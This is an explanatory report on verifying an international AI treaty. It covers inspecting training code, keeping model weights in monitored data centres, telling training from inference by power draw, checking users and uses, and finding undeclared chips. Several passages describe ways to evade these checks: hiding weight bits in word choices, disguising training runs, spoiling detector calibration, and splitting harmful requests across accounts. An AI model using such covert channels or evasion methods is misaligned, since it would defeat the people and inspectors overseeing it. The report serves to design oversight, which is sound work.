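| Transformer | Basic design of language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 | 42 minutes |
| RMSNorm | Keeps internal signals in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 | 2.4 hours |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up attention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 | 11 hours |
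| ZeRO | Divides training among many chips | Negligible | 50 | Needs more chips |

These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so the research as a whole took more computation. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips this small.

A method discovered in secret is most valuable in a large training run, and large runs are harder to hide. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of data, both of which bring greater benefits in larger runs. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A secret team would therefore be tempted to use a monitored data centre, where an inspector could notice the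 unfamiliar method in its training code. Scher considers inspecting this code one of the most valuable checks.

Past research may be a poor guide to research under a compute limit. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, and researchers under a limit would look for different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term limit might lead to algorithms that make increasingly good use of small training runs. An approach outside deep learning might never need a large training run.

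Some research needs no chips. A mathematician can derive a new training method on paper, and an engineer can memorize one and take it to another country. The better balance between model size and data, a gain of about 3.7 times in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, requires only knowing to increase both at the same rate. Searching a developer's files cannot show whether its former employees remember this rule. Interviews might reveal that someone has used it, but they depend on honest answers.

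Automated research would make hidden projects harder to find, because they would need fewer people who might reveal them. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* claim that leading companies are close to fully automating AI research, according to a summary by the think tank IFP. Scher notes that a capable model on a few unmonitored chips could then work through ideas and write the code for experiments. An inspector could screen the output of models running on declared chips for signs of banned research. Screening model output raises fewer legal objections than monitoring employees.

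### Which bans an inspector could check

A ban on using unapproved methods in large training runs is the easiest to check, because the inspector has the committed code, a finite list of approved methods to compare it with, and a way to replay parts of the run. AI readers are worst at finding undeclared additions, so the treaty should require a standard training program and have people examine every change to it.

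Verifying a ban on a sustained research programme at a declared developer is less certain, but many projects would leave too much evidence to disguise easily. The review should work best against a company that gradually drifts into prohibited research, and much less well against one that keeps a second team on separate machines. For bans on better chips, Scher focuses mainly on the makers of design software and the few companies that manufacture advanced chips, where inspectors could check whether new products improve in forbidden ways.

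An AI inspector can't verify a ban on small experiments, private discussion or knowledge. Scher guesses that criminal penalties could reduce the effort going into frontier research to 1–10 percent of its former level, but whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would have to uncover the research that continued in secret. A sudden, unexplained improvement in a developer's models might justify an investigation, though it would not prove that anyone had done banned research. Arms control negotiators accepted a similar limit in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could likewise rely on inspectors to keep new methods out of large training runs and leave small-scale research to national criminal law.

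## Checking where a model runs, who uses it and for what

A developer can train a model by permitted methods, follow every safety procedure and still break an agreement by how it uses the model, for example by sending a copy to a military laboratory or selling access to a banned group. A treaty that limits deployment relies on four claims by the developer: that it has declared every running copy, that only permitted users have access, that those users use the model only for permitted purposes, and that its own staff obey the same rules as the public.

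### Keeping the weights inside

Once a copy of the weights reaches an unmonitored building, nobody can check who uses it. A treaty could therefore require the developer to keep the weights in monitored data centres and send out only answers. Guards can search people for disks, but the answers have to leave, and a server can hide the weights in them. For example, where "large" and "big" would fit equally well, the server can choose "large" to send a 0 and "big" to send a 1. The text looks normal, and an accomplice outside collects the bits.

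*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) looks for such messages by re-running answers with the recorded seed, much as DiFR does to confirm which model is running. A separate gateway logs every question, answer and seed. An isolated server re-runs a random selection and flags any token that rounding is very unlikely to explain. A security team investigates large discrepancies.

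A thief can then hide data only in choices that rounding might explain. On a model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the capacity for smuggling data to less than 0.5 percent of the original. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 percent in its abstract and 0.01 percent in its introduction. The difference would matter to anyone investigating the alarms.

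Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, turned the scheme into a simple alarm that goes off at the first token it classes as dangerous. Over 250 answers, it went off for at least 98 percent of honest streams and missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed. Their own test adds up weaker evidence from many answers. It detected all of those attacks, typically after 6 to 14 answers, without a false alarm. But a thief who knows the seed can limit the changes to tokens where two candidates are almost tied. On one model, their test did not detect a leak of this kind, at 0.03 bits per token, within 250 answers.

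At that rate, a thief with one eight-chip server would need more than 500 years to send out a terabyte, but the fleet of 200,000 chips in Cankaya's examples could do it in about eight days. Rinberg and colleagues considered an intruder on an honest company's servers. Under a treaty, the smuggler may be the developer itself, which controls every server, the log and the seeds. The verifier would need network taps to check the log, and a test of more than 250 answers.

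Exact re-runs would close most of this gap. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya argues that they are possible if the developer records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Until exact re-runs are in use, slow leaks can still carry small secrets, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens at the undetected rate. If the developer had already stored an encrypted copy of a model elsewhere, that key would be enough to decrypt all of it.

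Baker and colleagues mention another form of containment, in which the weights stay encrypted and only chips with certain security features can decrypt them. Stolen weights would then be useless on ordinary chips, but the verifier would have to trust that those features are secure.

The building may also contain undeclared copies. Cankaya suggests removing them by filling the memory of a group of servers with random noise, which no program can compress, and then requesting randomly chosen pieces of it within a tight deadline. If a hidden model still occupies part of the memory, the servers have to fetch some of the noise from somewhere slower and miss the deadline. The developer then reloads only approved files. This takes tens of minutes for fast memory and hours for built-in drives. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's,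 so a copy might survive if it is moved to a neighbouring server.

A company's own location records are weaker evidence. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty ways to govern AI models in use, found that providers' regional records show where they admitted and routed a request, but not which physical chips processed it.

### Approved models and programs

One of the sample rules in Cankaya's draft would require every AI system to be approved before anyone, including the developer's staff, uses it. A system means a model together with its *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. To check compliance, the inspector takes a recorded request, re-runs it with the declared model and scaffold, and looks up their hashes on the approved list. Ordinary software can do this, but deciding whether a new system belongs on the list requires judgement.

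Such a list is hard to maintain for scaffolds because engineers may change an agent's instructions several times a day, and each change produces a new hash. The treaty could require approval only for new tools or permissions and let developers record small corrections in the log of declared changes. The list would still leave a large gap, because it covers only what the developer runs, and many customers build scaffolds on their own computers and only send requests to the model. This matters if, as Ansari argues, an agent's ability lies in the scaffold as much as in the model.

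### Telling use from training

A treaty may also reserve certain chips for running models. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan would pause all new training runs worldwide, probably by verifying that chips are used only to answer requests.

Re-running sampled answers gives good evidence that a server is answering users rather than training a model. If the approved weights and the user's text reproduce an answer, the weights had not been changed when the server produced it. Training has to carry changed weights from one step to the next. For the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section, those weights fill 800 gigabytes, while a request of a million tokens fills only a few megabytes, so a developer could not pass off a training step as a long request.

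Where there are no taps, an inspector can measure the electric current that a chip draws. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. In training, a model processes some text, calculates corrections to its weights and then applies them. The speed of this last step depends mostly on the speed of the memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. This dip does not occur when a model answers questions. A classifier distinguished training, answering questions and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

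Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. When trained on the other disguises, the classifier caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixed small LoRA updates with ordinary answers, 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the dip raised that to at least 98 percent.

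*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it doesn't require anticipating how other work might be disguised. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary answers, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate is excellent for one chip running a small model, but across 200,000 chips it would produce more than half a million false alarms a day. A verifier could use alarms to decide which records to open, but could not investigate every alarm.

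The developer can also spoil the calibration data that the detector learns from. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of this data completely hid one kind of disguised training. The detector still flagged undisguised training, so it appeared to work in a simple test. The verifier therefore has to control what the chip does while the data is recorded, for instance by re-running the declared work from committed files.

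Baker and colleagues point out that a small deployment can hide within the margin of error of all such sensors. If the margin is 1 percent of a fleet of 200,000 chips, the 2,000 chips within it could produce 4 million tokens a second, enough for 80,000 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. Baker and colleagues also doubt that whistleblowers or interviews would reliably expose a deployment that small, because it needs so few people. Taps and security features on the chips might expose it, since they can account for individual uses.

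The distinction between training and use may also matter less in future. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to tell apart with sensors as their designs converge. Reinforcement learning already consists largely of a model answering questions. A developer could generate millions of practice answers on chips reserved for ordinary use and run the short weight updates in a hidden building. The sensors would detect nothing unusual, and re-running the answers would confirm that they came from the approved model. An AI inspector reading the requests might notice thousands of attempts at the same mathematics problem, but an honest company testing its model would produce a similar pattern.

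### Matching users, keys and requests

Suppose only licensed companies may use a model. Each company's software sends a secret code, or *key*, with every request. The inspector needs the list of permitted users, the register of keys, the log of requests and the traffic recorded by the taps. It can then run these checks:

1. Every request in the log has a key that was valid at that moment.
2. Every key belongs to one account, and the account's verified owner was on the permitted list that day.
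3. Every answer in a random sample of the recorded traffic has an entry in the log.
4. The tokens in the log add up to the tokens on the bills and in the traffic.

If the log and the bills show 47 billion tokens in a day, but samples of the traffic indicate 50 billion, somebody received 3 billion tokens without an account. The traffic samples are the most important check, because a developer serving a secret user would leave that user out of its own records. By the sampling formula given earlier, a few hundred random draws would probably expose a secret user who received 1 percent of the answers.

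Most of these records already exist. Ansari found that, as of May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all linked requests to customer accounts. But OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for only 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. An inspector who came every three months would find about two-thirds of the default logs gone, so a treaty would need to require companies to keep logs for longer.

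An API key identifies an account but not who is using it, because customers can share keys or resell access, and thieves can steal keys. An AI inspector could look for an account whose requests come in many different writing styles, or for many accounts that seem to be working on one project. Both patterns also occur in large honest companies, so they would justify asking the customer about them but not accusing it of wrongdoing.

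A government that controls the developer can defeat identity checks more easily, because it can issue real passports to invented people. Ansari judges that fifteen of the twenty mechanisms in the review rely on technology that companies already sell, but that none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### Judging what people use the model for

Cankaya considers the banned use of an approved model the hardest violation to detect. The hashes match, the re-run succeeds and the user may have a licence, so the inspector has to read the conversation. Anthropic's Clio already does something similar, analysing what people use Claude for and showing staff only high-level summaries. Clio catches coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately does not connect it to automatic enforcement. Cankaya lists the precision of classifiers that detect banned use, and their resistance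 to deception, among the open research questions.

A classifier that is too unreliable to accuse anyone can still measure how common a use is. If it flags a share s of a random sample, has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate a, the true share is about

p = (s − a) / (d − a)

Suppose the classifier detects 90 percent of military conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If it flags 5.45 percent of the sample, about 5 percent of the conversations are military. The method is unreliable for rare uses. If the true share is 0.1 percent, the classifier flags 1.09 percent, about as many as a classifier with a 1.1 percent false-alarm rate would flag if there were no military use. The inspector would have to know the classifier's error rates very precisely, and the developer can change them by teaching its users to phrase military questions as commercial ones.

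Checking what a model is used for is even harder when someone divides harmful work into pieces that look harmless. A person planning to break into a company's network might ask for a program that lists software versions, then for an explanation of a published flaw, and later for help with deleting old log files. System administrators ask for all of these too, so the danger is visible only when someone reads the requests together. A user can make that difficult by spreading them over several weeks and accounts.

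Randomly sampling single requests hardly ever turns up two pieces of the same project. If the inspector reads one request in a million and a project consists of 20 requests, its chance of reading two or more of them is about one in five billion. Comparing every request with every other is impractical, because 17 billion requests a day form more than 10²⁰ pairs. A better method is to draw accounts at random and read everything each one did over a month. To catch people who use several accounts, the inspector could group accounts that share a payment method or are used to ask about the same target. A user who takes some of the pieces to another company's model would still escape detection.

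### Logs that only an agreed program can open

An inspector can read a month of requests only if somebody has kept them, and many business customers do not want the developer to. Under a no-storage contract, the developer can judge each request only as it arrives. The researchers who proposed the signed audit plans described earlier suggested a compromise in 2026:

1. The customer and the developer sign a plan of this kind.
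2. A program in secure hardware creates a pair of keys. It publishes the key that encrypts and keeps the one that decrypts, which works only for that program on that chip.
3. The developer encrypts each conversation with the published key and stores only the encrypted version.
4. When the developer wants to know something, it submits the question, the plan and the encrypted logs. The program decrypts the logs internally and rejects any question outside the plan.
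5. The program releases only the agreed result.

Releasing only totals for groups of three or more, as in the prototype's example of work chats, protects individuals, but it would also hide a single user who asks about nerve agents. A treaty could make an exception for a few grave uses and let the program report that at least one case exists, without giving a name. The treaty should also limit overlapping questions, because someone who asks for totals with and without one small office can work out what that office did, even if the program does not report on it directly.

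A treaty also changes who has a reason to cheat. The original design protects customers from a curious developer, but under a treaty the verifier asks the questions, and the developer, which stores the logs, may want to hide something. The developer could leave out conversations or encrypt invented ones. The verifier should receive a hash of each encrypted log as soon as it is created, and have the program compare a random sample of the logs with the traffic at the taps. Losing the decryption key would make all the logs unreadable, so the plan needs a backup of the key on a second machine and a penalty if both machines fail.

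### What users give up

Usage checks intrude on far more people than any other check described so far. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring a training run. A classifier that searches for weapons research can also be made to search for political opinions just by changing its instructions. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could centralise information and power, and recommend limiting it to large-scale computing.

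The conflict is more serious for some rules than for others. An inspector that recognises every case of misuse needs to read about 3,000 requests a day to catch a kind that makes up 0.1 percent of traffic. If the service handles 17 billion requests a day, a person who sends 20 a day has about a one in 800 chance that the inspector reads any of them in a year. Most people could probably accept that, especially if the inspector is a program that keeps no record of what it reads. Sampling would miss a one-off request for help making a nerve agent, though. An inspector that read every request to find it would wrongly flag 170,000 a day, even with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

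A treaty between rivals should therefore use sampling to enforce limits on large-scale use, and leave the search for individual criminals to companies and national police. The instructions that the inspector's classifier follows should also be public, so that citizens can see what it looks for. Publishing them helps people avoid detection, but secret instructions would let either government search for whatever it liked.

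### Models that only staff use

Developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and some models never leave the company. Checks through the public interface don't cover any of this internal use.

Outsiders learn little about internal use. Companies have to disclose very little about how far they have automated their own research, and they volunteer only limited information. Even Transluce, one of the assessors inside OpenAI, may publish nothing about models that only staff use. Ansari cites research finding that the EU's AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but adds that the practical side of those duties is still undeveloped. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, the METR staff member mentioned earlier expects audits and embedded assessments to achieve a lot, but warns that anything short of open research makes it harder to know whether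 to trust powerful AI systems.

An inspector can technically check internal requests in the same way as public ones if the taps are in the right place. A tap on the cable leaving the building doesn't record requests that an employee inside sends to a model inside. Cankaya notes that when chips are answering requests, the monitored unit can be as small as a group of a few hundred chips. A tap around each such group would record every request and answer, whoever sent the request. Staff and their AI agents would need registered keys too, and each agent would need a named person responsible for it.

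Requiring approval for every new checkpoint before its first use would stop ordinary development, because a checkpoint may exist for only a day and safety researchers have to test models without safeguards. A treaty could instead allow brief tests on a small, declared group of chips and require approval before a model gets wider internal use, such as writing the company's code. The inspector could check both limits by counting chips and keys, without judging the purpose of each experiment.

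### How far each claim can be trusted

An inspector could reliably check the copies in known buildings by re-running a random sample of recorded answers with the approved model, but it cannot show that no copy exists elsewhere. Containment helps most with models that the developer trained after monitoring began, and not at all with models whose weights are already public.

An inspector can reliably check whether each request comes from a permitted account, as long as it starts from the recorded traffic rather than the developer's log. It can establish much less about who is using the account, and very little if a hostile government vouches for the users.

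How well an inspector can verify claims about use depends on how common the forbidden use is. An inspector could support a finding that at least 90 percent of a service's traffic is civilian, if it has tested its classifier on similar conversations and both sides accept a margin of error. It could not certify that nobody used the model to plan an attack, especially if the planner split the work into ordinary questions.

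An inspector can check internal use as thoroughly as public use, but only if there are network taps on all connections to the servers that staff use. Without the taps, the inspector has only the developer's own records, and there are no customers whose bills or complaints might contradict those records.

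## Checking that nothing was left out of the declaration

An inspector can show that a declared activity complies with a rule by examining a finite set of files, but to show that the developer does nothing else, the inspector would have to rule out unlisted models, datasets and buildings. Random sampling cannot do this, however large the sample, because it only selects from records that somebody has listed.

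For every kind of rule, checking that a declaration is complete is harder than checking that the declared work complies. A developer can keep forbidden text out of the declared training run and use it in an undeclared one. An inspector could measure the declared model's abilities perfectly and still learn nothing about a stronger, undeclared model that is helping someone design a weapon.

### The least-watched route

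Two of the four claims into which Baker and colleagues divide verification concern completeness: that the known data centres have no unexplained use, and that no hidden ones exist. A developer has to deceive the verifier about only one of the four. If d₁ to d₄ are the chances of catching a false claim of each kind, the whole scheme catches a careful developer with a probability of about

min(d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄)

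If the chances are 99, 95, 80 and 30 percent, the result is 30 percent, the lowest of the four. Better capability tests that raise the 95 to 99 would not change the result.

The rule is approximate. The least-watched route may be so expensive that a developer prefers a riskier one. Baker and colleagues also point out that the rule ignores small violations that add up. A developer that needs 10,000 chips could take 5,000 from a declared data centre and put 5,000 in a hidden building. If the verifier would find 10,000 chips in one place 60 percent of the time, but 5,000 only 20 percent of the time, splitting them cuts the chance that the verifier finds any to 36 percent, assuming the two searches are independent. As a safety margin, they propose that each search be able to detect half the amount that the treaty treats as a serious violation.

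### Accounting for every chip-hour

Nobody can list the undeclared activities, but the verifier can list something they all need. Baker and colleagues choose AI chips, because data and algorithms fit on a disk and electricity has too many other uses. The accounts work roughly like this:

1. Meters on the servers' power supplies record how many hours the chips worked.
2. The inspector calculates from the declared models, data and code how many operations the declared jobs required, and re-runs parts of them.
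3. It converts the operations into chip-hours, using the speed that such jobs should reach.
4. It subtracts the result from the metered hours and asks the developer to explain the rest.

In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for 7.1 million, 100,000 are unexplained. On H100s running at 40 percent of full speed, that is about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, which is more than 10,000 times the computation needed to give a 400-billion-parameter model the backdoor described earlier, though not enough to train a leading model.

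A developer can also free up computing time for undeclared work by understating its efficiency. If it declares that its jobs ran at 30 percent of full speed when they ran at 45 percent, a third of the declared time is available for something else. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume efficient use and offer technical help to honest developers who fall short. The main cost is equipment. Precise accounts might require a sensor for every chip, which means millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

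An inspector could use a power meter on the whole building as a cross-check, without needing a declaration of what each job did. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the rhythm of training, in which chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results. In simulations, the method detected nearly all undisguised training, and over a full day it detected most runs that used the best disguise the researchers found. The disguise varied the amount of work in each step, and in small real training runs it took 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. Nobody has tried the method on a real data centre, and it would also flag other work with a similar rhythm.

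Sensors can also fail without any sign. When undeclared training spoiled the calibration data of Kimpson's chip-level detector, the detector raised fewer alarms on both undeclared training and honest work, so its records didn't show the problem.

### Chips in unknown buildings

Accounts of known chips cannot reveal unknown ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that the search for hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Public records trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the others are probably traceable too, but perhaps a million are not.

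Satellites can usually spot a site with the power of 10,000 H100s, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. A site with 1,000 has the same sort of coolers as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. If the owner is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even one with 10,000 to 100,000 would go undetected. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a seabed site with 100,000 feasible, but the chips need so much hands-on repair that an ordinary-looking industrial building would be an easier place to hide them.

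Plan A is more hopeful, and expects 98.5 percent of existing chips to be tracked down, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could acquire 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. Of 20.2 million chips, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000. Plan A acknowledges substantial uncertainty, and even the low end is enough for serious work.

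### Gaps in the developer's own records

An AI inspector can look for undeclared projects in the files of declared ones, because large projects leave traces in each other's files. A test report may compare the declared model with "the March model", which appears nowhere in the declaration. Training run numbers may jump from 412 to 431. A dataset may contain answers from an undeclared teacher model, or the accounts may show a lease on a building for which the declaration lists no chips. Nuclear inspectors caught North Korea through an inconsistency of this kind. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that the first inspections showed the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

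Language models are bad at noticing what is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had AI judges rate doctors' notes against transcripts of the consultations. Each flawed note was paired with an intact version, so a judge that guessed would rate the flawed one lower half the time. Eight types of judge rated the flawed note lower 79 to 94 percent of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact was missing. Rewording the instructions or letting several judges vote did not make them usable.

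Having the judge list every fact in the transcript and then look for each one in the note worked better than asking it whether anything was missing. One version of this method caught 36.9 percent of the flawed notes, with false alarms on 6.2 percent of the intact ones. Another caught 24.6 percent, with 2.7 percent false alarms. A treaty inspector should likewise list every model, dataset, building and chip order mentioned anywhere in the files and then look for each in the declaration. At these rates the inspector would still miss a lot, but would have more than one chance to catch a model mentioned in fifty files.

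Record-keeping rules can make gaps easier to see. *AbsenceBench* (2025), an earlier test of the same weakness, found that models did much better when a marker showed where text had been removed. Numbering every training run, chip order and staff contract consecutively would serve the same purpose, and ordinary software could check for missing numbers.

Reading these records takes little effort once the inspector has access. The method works best against a developer that hides one project among many others in the same organisation. It fails against a second team that has its own building, accounts and computers, and whose work no declared file mentions. In the medical tests, the transcript always contained the missing fact, but a careful developer will leave it out of both documents.

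Repeat visits also help inspectors find hidden projects. An inspector with a 20 percent chance of noticing one on each visit has an 89 percent chance over ten visits, if the visits are independent. Visits that repeat the same checklist are not independent, so each visit needs new questions, prompted by whatever has changed, such as a sudden improvement in a product, a group of engineers who no longer appear in any project, or a new power contract. Assessors embedded in a company are well placed to suggest such questions. This open-ended search takes up the developer's staff time and reveals more of its secrets than a fixed one would.

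### People who know

Large projects also need people. The published lists of contributors name 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, and Baker and colleagues note that these probably leave out others who could reveal a violation, such as builders, suppliers and maintenance staff. If each person who knows about a violation independently reports it with probability q, the sampling formula given earlier yields the verifier's chance of hearing about it:

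| People who know | Each has a 1% chance of reporting | Each has a 0.1% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |

In practice, the chances that each person will speak up are not independent, since one arrest can frighten everybody into silence. A developer can also choose loyal people and tell each of them very little.

A whistleblower programme tries to raise q. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer regularly send relevant staff to an office that the verifier has secured. Every visit lasts equally long, so nobody can tell who reported something. Visitors read the part of the declaration about their own work, on a screen that neither side's representative can see, and say whether it is true. This helps because an engineer may not know that a project is illegal but will know that the declaration omits it. Rewards may also help. The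 US financial regulator awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, at 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. A witness from a state laboratory might want asylum more than money. Rewards also tempt people to invent violations, so the verifier should pay only after confirming a report independently.

People can reveal things in interviews without meaning to. For example, two engineers may give different accounts of what a group of servers did in March, and an AI inspector can compare both with the job logs. Interviews are cheap and familiar, but a small, well-rehearsed group can defeat them.

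National intelligence agencies don't need the developer's cooperation, so they are the main hope for detecting a fully separate project. But their evidence is hard for others to check, and smaller countries have to rely on the agencies of larger ones. Scher and Thiergart judge that all these kinds of human sources could be ready in under a year, far sooner than most of the hardware.

Automation could shrink a hidden project from 300 people to ten, leaving fewer potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but that person would be another potential witness.

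### What nuclear inspectors missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material from civilian facilities. It aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material from declared sites. As far as anyone knows, no country has tried to divert a significant quantity from a site under these standard safeguards. But according to Baker, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while the safeguards were in force, and the inspectors did not notice. This fits the argument about the least-watched route, because governments had designed the system to watch declared sites and the countries that wanted to cheat used undeclared ones.

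After Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which allows inspections almost anywhere in a country at 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of no country that has built a secret plant for making nuclear fuel or weapons material while under the protocol, though few have seriously tested it. The agency still depends on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. Its verification budget was about $150 million in 2022. For 2021, even with the stronger powers, it had not finished assessing whether 60 of 132 countries had undeclared nuclear activity.

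*Who Watches?*, a 2026 analysis from Uppsala University by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. But international bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, which follow up a suspicion, although they ran only 21 percent of all mechanisms. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but it suggests a problem for an agreement between the United States and China, which would probably rely on mutual inspection and would also need searches for undeclared sites.

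Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that countries tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector. They propose that an anomaly in computing records automatically trigger one. In the data, all seven bans on concealment come from two-party treaties, so a US-China agreement could follow precedent and ban disguising a data centre, regardless of what runs inside it.

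### How much doubt a government will accept

In *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) doubts that better tools will settle whether a declaration is complete. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate, rather than a scientific calculation, and the complete ban failed.

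Daley expects the difficulties to reinforce each other in the case of AI. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the treaty on the other side use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI makes this worse, because even a series of harmless-looking reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. The objection is strongest for checks of completeness, because the verifier has to ask about every building, chip and engineer, including those involved in secret military work.

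One reply is to limit what each check reveals. An AI inspector that releases a single word reveals less than a visiting official, but many such answers together reveal more, so the treaty has to cap their number. Daley's own partial answer is to aim to detect serious cheating early enough to respond, rather than to prove that nothing is hidden. For example, the parties could agree on a 90 percent chance of finding a hidden site of 50,000 chips within six months. Nobody could then reject the treaty merely because 100 chips might be in a container somewhere. That works as long as 100 chips cannot do much harm, but better algorithms keep lowering the number of chips needed to do it.

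The other objection is that somebody still has to interpret the evidence. An unexplained 100,000 chip-hours could be a meter error or the visible part of a secret project. Officials who negotiated the treaty may favor the innocent explanation, while the treaty's opponents may favor the other. Even if an AI inspector estimates how likely each explanation is, people still have to decide whether to accuse a government.

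Baker and colleagues propose a series of steps that the parties could agree on before anything goes wrong. When a site looks suspicious, the verifier first asks for an explanation, then concentrates its checks there. If doubt remains, it may let the inspection program release more detail or let more people read the files. In an extreme case, it can demand that the chips stop while it investigates. Partial penalties would deter a developer from combining many ambiguous violations into a large one. These steps limit how long officials can ignore an alarm, but people still have to judge whether an explanation is good enough. The developer should therefore commit to each explanation, so that a later inspector can, for example, check a claim about a faulty meter against the repair records.
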